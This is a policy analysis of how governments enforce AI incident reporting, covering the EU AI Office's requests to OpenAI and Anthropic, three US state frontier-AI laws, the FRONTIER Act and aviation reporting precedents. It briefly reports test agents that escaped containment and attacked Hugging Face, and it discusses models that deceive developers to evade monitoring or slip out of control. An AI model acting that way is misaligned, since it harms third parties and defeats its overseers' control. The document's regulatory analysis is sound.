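The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining those powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also places them in that week. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, possibly because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

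According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned safety, including how providers used outside testers and monitored their models after release. Others concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. The Act requires evaluations but does not expressly require outside evaluators, although the Code requires them in most cases.

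The safety questions were general, and the Commission then turned to the two companies:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First requests to providers, mostly about general practices |
| By 9 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents |
| 6 November | More specific questions to both companies about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
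| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings |

The October date comes from *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. KultureGeek gives the date of the replies.

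Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, some incidents go unreported because the companies have not noticed them. A larger fine for withholding information would not help with these, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might.

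The AI Office has some ways of getting information without relying on providers' reports. It runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on the companies' models. A panel of 60 independent experts can send it alerts, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says can lead to information requests and evaluations. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Whistleblowers are probably the most useful source on incidents inside a company, because tests of a finished model would not reveal what an earlier version did.

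The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether a provider can be fined for ignoring them. Under several other EU laws, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely but not for declining to answer. For general-purpose models, the article on Mondaq describes information requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows a fine for not complying with one. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating in each request that not responding can lead to a fine.

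On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish a breach, and the rules set no deadline for finishing them.

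The AI Office has moved faster from one step to the next than the FDA did over missing trial results, though it also has far fewer companies to watch. Its resources are limited. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that joined others in calling for firm enforcement, wanted these staff to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

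Political pressure may make the Commission more cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so fining either could lead to a trade dispute. Information requests attract less opposition, which is a good reason to have them, but companies may conclude that the Commission will not go further.

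### Whether the Act covers models under test

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking part in tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Commission therefore has no power to act on the incidents. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory to learn how to prevent it. If every failed test could lead to an investigation, they might run fewer tests or record less about them.

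The argument for applying the Act starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the companies' mistake was running dangerous tests without adequate containment, regardless of what the agents then did.

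The exemption also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but neither company meant to run such a trial, so this exception probably does not help the Commission much.

The Commission has asked which models caused the incidents, and whether it has a case may depend on the answer. A company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe can hardly claim that the test took place before the model reached the market. The exemption fits an unreleased model much better, though Article 55's reference to development would mean little if nothing before release could count.

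The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish them for anything they did before 2 August 2026. The procedural regulation allows fines for up to five years after a breach, but it has no provision on breaches before 2 August.

The Commission would have a simpler case if either company's November replies were misleading. The replies came well after the power to fine took effect, and supplying misleading information is a separate ground for a fine. The companies might still object that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research, but that would be a weak defence for giving a false answer.

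## American state laws and federal bills on frontier AI

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI. Each requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and relies mainly on fines that the state's attorney general has to seek in court. Congress has not yet legislated but is considering several bills, one of which would replace the states' reporting rules with federal ones and let the government suspend a model.

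### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, in an amended form that the governor signed in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July. It borrows many of its duties from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

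| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Mainly large frontier developers |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours |
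| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus up to $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | A separate maximum for repeat violations, plus $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
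| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the department imposing the daily penalty | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The New York penalties come from Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and the Illinois daily charge comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later date for Illinois's frameworks and audits. The law firm argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models nationwide.

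Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. This should make hiding safety information riskier, since an outsider will look at the developer's records even if nobody suspects a breach. But a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising little in its framework.

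### When an incident counts

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers who advise companies on the law, point out that it does not define "discover". A company could argue that it only suspected an incident until its investigation ended.

New York's wording gives developers less room to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can begin as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer operating in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline, so California's longer one may soon make little difference.

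In California and New York, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. That makes sense in an emergency, because the police can act on a warning and an office that collects reports may not be able to.

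What counts as an incident limits these duties more than the deadlines do. New York's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
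- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable if nobody has been hurt. The thieves may have had the model for months by the time someone is. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would also fall outside the third category if it injured nobody, though it might fit the fourth if the agents had deceived OpenAI. California similarly narrowed its definition while SB 53 was before the legislature. A legislative analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

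There is a reasonable argument for defining reportable incidents narrowly. Developers see many minor failures, and an office with few technical staff could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But if a state receives reports only of incidents that have already hurt people, it gets little warning of the next one.

Both states also let a developer that learns more after its first report decide whether to correct it: the developer "may" file an amended report. A company that left out a crucial fact, as Cruise did in its crash reports, could let its first report stand. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A report that was honest when filed might qualify for this exemption even after the company learns it was wrong.

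### Risk inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, for example to write code or run experiments. A model could escape its developer's control during this period, when outsiders may not know it exists.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Gray and Noveroske say these summaries are due every three months. New York sets the same interval but lets a developer and the state agree on another reasonable schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

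Regular summaries are easier to enforce than incident reports because they are due on fixed dates. A company that sends nothing for a quarter has either missed the deadline or must explain why it assessed nothing.

However, the developer chooses what goes into the summary and does not have to attach the tests or their full results. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public. Keeping them confidential protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be more candid, but it also means outside researchers cannot spot an implausible summary the way economists spotted Argentina's implausible inflation figures.

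### Who can bring a case

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows. A developer with revenue below $500 million therefore faces no fine under that section for failing to report. This protects small companies, but it would also protect a new company with billions of dollars from investors, a very capable model and almost no revenue.

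The section allows a fine of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. It does not provide for a warning, a cure period or a daily charge. The attorney general can presumably write to a company before suing, but the law sets out no steps between a missed deadline and a lawsuit.

In California and New York, enforcement also depends on cooperation between agencies, because the office that receives the reports is separate from the attorney general, who brings the cases. New York requires its office to consider forwarding reports, and California's emergency office may forward them to appropriate state agencies. Illinois avoids this problem by having developers send incident reports to the attorney general as well.

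Only California's law was in force in 2026, so no other state could yet impose a penalty. Outsiders can also do little to check whether developers have complied. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency office publishes only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Nobody outside the state government can count overdue incident reports the way campaigners can count overdue clinical trials on a public website.

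Employees are another source of information. In California, they can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers, and can recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But lawmakers removed contractors from these protections. This gap is significant if a developer hires outside specialists to test its models, because a contractor may be the first to see a dangerous result.

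### What $1 million means to a large developer

Anthropic put its annualised revenue at over $47 billion in May 2026. This figure scales up recent revenue to a full year, so it is not the same as a year's actual income. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company was earning about $89,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ ($47,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600) ≈ 11 minutes

California's maximum fine equals about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Even for a company just above the law's threshold, with revenue of $500 million, it equals only about 17.5 hours of revenue.

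California and New York both cut their maximum fines before their laws took effect. California reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original fines would have been small for Anthropic, which earns $10 million in less than two hours.

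The total penalty depends on how the law counts violations. If a company hides ten incidents and each missing report is a separate violation, California could seek $10 million. New York could seek up to $28 million if it treated the last nine as repeat violations, which carry a higher maximum, though a court might apply that maximum only to a company the state had already penalised.

Counting each day has a much larger effect. The table below assumes one violation that lasts a year and compares the state fines with penalties in two federal bills, using Anthropic's May figure:

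| Penalty | After one day | After 30 days | After a year | Revenue equal to a year's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| Schatz–Warner bill, $250,000 a day | $250,000 | $7.5 million | $91 million | 17 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day | $1 million | $30 million | $365 million | 2.8 days |

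Even $365 million is less than 1 percent of the revenue figure, and well below the 3 percent of turnover that the EU can impose as a fine. But a daily penalty gives a company a reason to file today rather than next month. Under SB 53, a company that has already missed the deadline may gain little by filing, though it might reduce its fine, which depends on severity.

The fine also has to exceed what the company gains by concealing the incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing a dangerous test result would delay a new model by a week, and that the model would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. The company would gain about $90 million by staying silent. California's fine could not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. A penalty of $1 million a day would match the gain after 90 days of concealment.

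This calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. A lawsuit by California accusing a developer of hiding an incident would alarm the developer's business customers and could encourage stricter laws. But the state has to discover the incident first, and a small maximum fine gives the attorney general less reason to use scarce staff time looking for hidden incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act

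The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among its six sponsors, according to BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation. It would put a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of reporting and sort developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties, each tier adding to the one above |
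|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents within 72 hours, and publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, pay for an annual audit and send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verifier |

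The bill avoids two weaknesses of the state laws. Its penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to all frontier developers, including those with little revenue. The bill also counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose model broke out of a test environment would probably have to report the escape within three days, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

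The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply. Unlike a single fine, an injunction exposes a company to further punishment by the court if it still does not comply.

The penalty for failing to register is lighter. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement with details such as its owners and contacts. In theory this excludes companies that do not file, but the specific penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is sensible for missing paperwork but would not stop a large company that wanted to hide its owners, so the injunction would matter more.

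The bill is weaker on false reports. It expressly prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in the public report on a new model, and penalises material omissions in the reports that very large developers file after an assessment, but it has no similar rule for incident reports. Prosecutors could use general laws against false records, as they did with Cruise, but they might have to prove intent. The Under Secretary would also lack a general power to demand documents and test a model, which the European Commission has.

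### Licensed verifiers

The independent verifiers are the bill's main protection against incomplete information. Very large developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limits on its access in its report. Each assessment would go through these steps:

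1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about any recommended changes.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

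Sending the first report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from persuading the verifier to soften a finding before the government sees it.

A verifier that ignores a problem to please a client also risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out.

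But the developer still chooses the verifier, and a strict verifier may struggle to win clients in a market with so few very large developers. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether verifiers are independent. These would help, but having the government assign verifiers would address the problem more directly.

The bill also does not expressly penalise a developer that ignores a verifier's recommendations. The developer has to reply on time, and the public can see that the verifier was dissatisfied. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check whether anything has changed. The next sanction is an emergency order, which requires a much more serious danger.

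The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If the rules took the full 180 days, the first assessments could be about 18 months away, even with immediate licensing.

### Emergency orders and the June shutdown

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as New York's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An order could cover only part of a model's use, such as particular customers or purposes, or allow use with specified safeguards. For example, the Secretary could stop customers from using a model for cybersecurity work while still allowing its other uses, much as ICCAT bans a fleet from keeping one species.

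A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew an order only after making a new finding of danger. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and someone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

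The Secretary could not use this power simply because a company had withheld a report. As with the EU's interim measures, the government would need separate evidence of danger. For ordinary breaches of the reporting duties, the bill provides for a lawsuit seeking a penalty or an injunction, with no formal warning or cure period beforehand. It also has no *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for developers that report promptly and in good faith.

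After an export-control directive in June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, regardless of how they had used them. The directive was not a sanction for failing to report information, but the episode shows how widely exclusion can affect customers and suggests why a government would hesitate to withdraw a model over missing information.

If the two models had brought in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, an invented share, each day without them would have cost the company about $32 million, equal to 32 maximum fines under SB 53. The company might have recovered some of this by moving customers to its other models. Customers would also have had costs, such as testing a replacement and rewriting software. An authority that can impose only a $1 million fine or losses on this scale has no suitable penalty for a developer that withholds a serious test result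 for two months.

The FRONTIER Act would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still use export controls for other reasons, so a company might argue in court about the real reason for a restriction.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is meant to displace. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", so the bill does not displace them.

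Companies would benefit from one set of deadlines and one definition of an incident. The states would lose their own rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for the federal penalty. California's attorney general could then seek $1 million a day, instead of the $1 million per violation that state law now allows.

However, a state could not sue a company while the federal attorney general had a case against it for the same violation, and a federal case would pause an earlier state case. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on. Having several authorities made it harder for Cruise to hide what had happened, and this tactic would weaken that protection.

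California and New York already have a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. Each can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. Companies would not have to file the same report several times, and the states could still act if the federal government did not.

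The FRONTIER Act would not protect whistleblowers, although members of the public could report incidents to the Under Secretary. California's whistleblower protections might survive because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas the bill reserves for federal law, but a court might have to decide.

### Two narrower bills and the next Congress

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The daily penalty is a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's, but a permanent board might impose it more often than an attorney general with many other cases.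 The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Including dangerous capabilities is useful because developers would have to report what a model can do before anyone misuses it. But the department would first have to consult developers and decide which models the law covers and what is serious enough to report.

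The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a combined AI package that could get a floor vote in December.

The November elections changed those plans by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

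Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. President Trump can still veto bills passed by the new majorities, which are too small to override him without Republican votes. New York's and Illinois's laws are therefore likely to take effect on 1 January, before Congress has agreed on a federal replacement.

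## What the cases show about design and cost

If Congress writes its own reporting rules next year, it will have to decide how much discretion to give officials and how to treat a company that reports a problem it caused. Other authorities have already tried different approaches.

| Case | Duty | Main intermediate sanction | Automatic escalation? | Who bears the cost | Observed effect | Main failure |
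|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and IOSCO | Accurate statistics; power to share trading records | Public censure; loss of posts and votes | Not at the IMF | The member | Argentina complied, but only after an election; IOSCO gained signatories | The IMF's next sanction meant little to a country that was not borrowing |
| ICCAT | Catches by species | Ban on keeping that species | Yes, on paper | Fishing crews | Reporting seems to have improved | False zeros pass the check |
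| CITES | Annual trade reports | Suspension of wildlife trade | Largely, after three missed years | Exporters | 14 of 16 warned countries filed within about six months | Some countries lapsed again |
| Medicare and Medicaid | Quality and COVID-19 data | Payment cuts and weekly fines | Yes, for both | Hospitals and nursing homes | 98.3 percent of eligible hospitals filed in 2004 | Homes left out over 40 percent of major falls |
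| INPO | Openness to inspectors | Poor rating, seen by peers and the insurer | No | The operator and its executives | Probably hastened resignations at Peach Bottom | Depended on the NRC |
| Clinical trials | Trial results | Letters, then daily fines | No | The sponsor | Sponsors filed a median of 22 days after a letter | Few letters and no fines |
| Cruise | Crash reports | Fines and extra reporting | No | The company and its staff | Cruise corrected four earlier reports | The heaviest sanction came first |
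| EU AI Act | Evaluations, incidents, access to models | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | No | The developer, and customers if it withdraws a model | Only questions by early December 2026 | No daily charge |
| US state AI laws | Incidents and summaries of internal risk | Fines of $1 million to $3 million | No | The developer | Too early to tell | Small fines and narrow definitions |

The evidence is much better for missing reports than for false ones. CITES and Medicare officials could identify missing reports from missed deadlines, and most of the parties they threatened then filed. False reports came to light through other people's records, such as provincial price data in Argentina and hospital bills for nursing home residents. Hardly any of these results come from a comparison with similar parties that faced no sanction, so they support only a rough ranking of the designs.

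### When escalation should be automatic

Automatic escalation works best when officials can establish a breach without much judgement. CMS could do this for nursing homes' weekly COVID-19 reports, but the FDA often could not do it for clinical trials because it first had to work out whether the law covered each trial.

A rule that sets penalties automatically also protects officials from pressure. If Washington objects to a fine on a powerful American company, a commissioner who applied a published formula can point to it instead of having to defend the fine as a choice.

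The trigger for reporting has to be clear, or companies will use gaps in it to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a study by Kesari of state laws that make companies report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

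Heavy sanctions work poorly as automatic rules. If the law forced CMS to terminate every hospital that missed a deadline, officials would probably find reasons to count late data as on time. It makes more sense to apply lighter sanctions automatically and give officials discretion over those that hurt outsiders. Officials should still have to recommend the next step or publish their reasons for holding back. Some IMF directors wanted part of this in 2004, and it would at least have made the Fund explain its patience with Argentina.

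### Fines that fit the company

A fixed fine is easy to calculate and leaves little to argue about, but it doesn't vary with what the company can afford. A $1,000 fine may hurt a small nursing home, while California's $1 million maximum equals about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

Basing the fine on turnover adjusts it to the size of established companies, and the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million covers new developers with few sales. Medicare's payment cut and ICCAT's ban adjust to size automatically.

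Turnover only measures what a company can pay, which may be quite different from what it gains by concealment. A large company may gain almost nothing by hiding a minor incident, while a small one may depend entirely on its next release. Turnover is therefore better for setting the maximum fine than the actual fine, which should depend on how long the company withheld the information and what it stood to gain.

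### Notices, cure periods and the way back

The FDA's letters show that a private notice can deal with neglect with little effort, but INPO's private pressure on Peach Bottom's owner achieved little. The obvious compromise is a private notice with a date on which it becomes public. An authority can publish that a report is missing without publishing what other reports contain, so customers learn who is withholding and companies that file keep their confidentiality.

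Cure periods are often much longer than they look because they include the time officials take to send the next notice, as the FDA's delays show. An authority could instead let charges build from the original deadline and cancel them if a first-time offender files within the cure period. A company that forgot would pay nothing, but one that delayed on purpose would risk owing the accumulated charges. The cure period also has to suit the reporting duty, since a month's grace would defeat the purpose of a 72-hour deadline for incidents.

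A sanction should end quickly once the missing report is filed, but the violation should stay on record and count toward later sanctions. CITES lifts suspensions quickly but doesn't count past violations, so a country that files can then miss two more years of reports before it faces another suspension. CMS handled this better with nursing homes, whose weekly fines did not reset after a week of compliance.

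The party also has to get something back when it complies, which overlapping sanctions can prevent, as they did for São Tomé's commercial trade.

### A daily charge for a missed deadline

Suppose a developer gains $200,000 for every day it holds back a report, and the authority is certain to notice. The figures are invented, but they show why a continuing penalty works differently from a single fine:

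| Days late | Gain from delay | Net result with a one-off $1 million fine | Net result with $250,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | −$800,000 | −$50,000 |
| 5 | $1 million | 0 | −$250,000 |
| 10 | $2 million | +$1 million | −$500,000 |
| 30 | $6 million | +$5 million | −$1.5 million |

The one-off fine stops deterring after day five, when the gain from delay equals the fine. The daily charge exceeds each day's gain by $50,000, however long the delay lasts. For delays of up to three days, the one-off fine is larger than the total daily charge, so adding a small fixed fine to the daily charge would discourage short delays as well.

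It is fair to assume that the authority will notice a missing quarterly summary, because it knows when the summary is due, but not that it will discover a hidden incident. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, a charge of $250,000 a day has an expected cost of $75,000 a day, even if the authority backdates the charge to the original deadline and always collects it. To deter concealment, the charge would have to exceed about $667,000 a day.

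Backdating the charge also makes confessing more expensive as time passes. After a year, a company that came forward would owe about $91 million for certain, while one that stayed silent would only risk owing it. The authority can avoid this by starting the daily charge when it asks for the information. It can punish the earlier concealment with a separate penalty and reduce that penalty for companies that come forward.

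### Penalties for what a report reveals

A company that has caused harm may be more afraid of the penalty for the harm than of the penalty for hiding it. Let C be the penalty it faces if it reports, K the extra penalty for concealment and p the chance of discovery. If it conceals the harm and the authority finds out, it pays both. Reporting is cheaper only when

C < p × (C + K), or K > C × (1 − p) ÷ p

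If p is 0.3 and C is $3 million, K has to exceed $7 million. An authority that raises the penalty for causing harm therefore has to raise the penalty for concealment by more than twice as much, or it will make reporting less attractive.

A safe harbour reduces C for companies that report promptly and honestly, but leaves it unchanged for those that conceal. If a company that reports pays half, or $1.5 million, K has to exceed only $2 million. A lighter penalty for reporting therefore means that a realistic penalty for concealment can be enough. However, no authority can give back the customers a company loses when an incident becomes public, so a safe harbour usually needs some confidentiality too.

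Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. But they also cite Kesari's estimate that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because it deterred careless security. A safe harbour that removed all consequences might lose that benefit.

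### How aviation got people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost crashed there in the same way. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

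The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that waived discipline for those who used it. Pilots and controllers distrusted the agency, and most aviation organisations opposed the programme. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff removed names and other identifying details from each report, usually aiming to finish within 72 hours.

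In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) says that reports increased about tenfold and treats this as support for immunity. But the FAA had already offered to waive discipline under its own programme, so the increase is arguably better evidence that people care who receives their reports.

Evidence on legal protection itself comes from cases where it changed or failed:

- In 1968 the FAA acknowledged that fear of enforcement might be keeping people from reporting near misses between aircraft, and it granted them immunity. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) gives the end of that policy as 31 December 1971. Eisenbraun says that so few reports came in afterwards that the agency abandoned the system.
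- In Denmark, a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. The next year it received half as many as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).
- In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport. The court found three of them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports still fell by 50 percent, as Moxon reported for the news site FlightGlobal.

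In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory by law, but barred the authorities from disclosing reports or using them to prosecute the people who filed them. After two years there was "a clear improvement in reporting", according to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

These are simple before-and-after comparisons, mostly from organisations that wanted more reporting. Danish aviation is unlikely to have become twice as safe just as its reports became public, so fewer incidents probably don't explain the fall in reports there. Reporting is also high where nobody expects blame. Pilots have little to fear from reporting a collision with wildlife, and Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their paper, cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 percent of such collisions involving commercial aircraft.

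### Whether immunity protects the careless

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to end the immunity in 1979 because he thought it let people escape responsibility. A single timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if other people had seen the violation. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. Bond said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

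The programme's supporters accepted that some people abused it but thought the numbers were small. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. In a sample of about 3,300 such enquiries from 1978, only 175 matched a report. The immunity never covered crimes or accidents, and the FAA could still punish recklessness if it had independent evidence.

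Bond's figures do show a real drawback, and the compromise reduced it without ending the immunity. From 1979, immunity protected only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation since the programme began and could prove they had filed within ten days. The FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation, but not impose a fine or suspension. In effect, a careless pilot could escape punishment once, but the recorded violation would count against them the next time.

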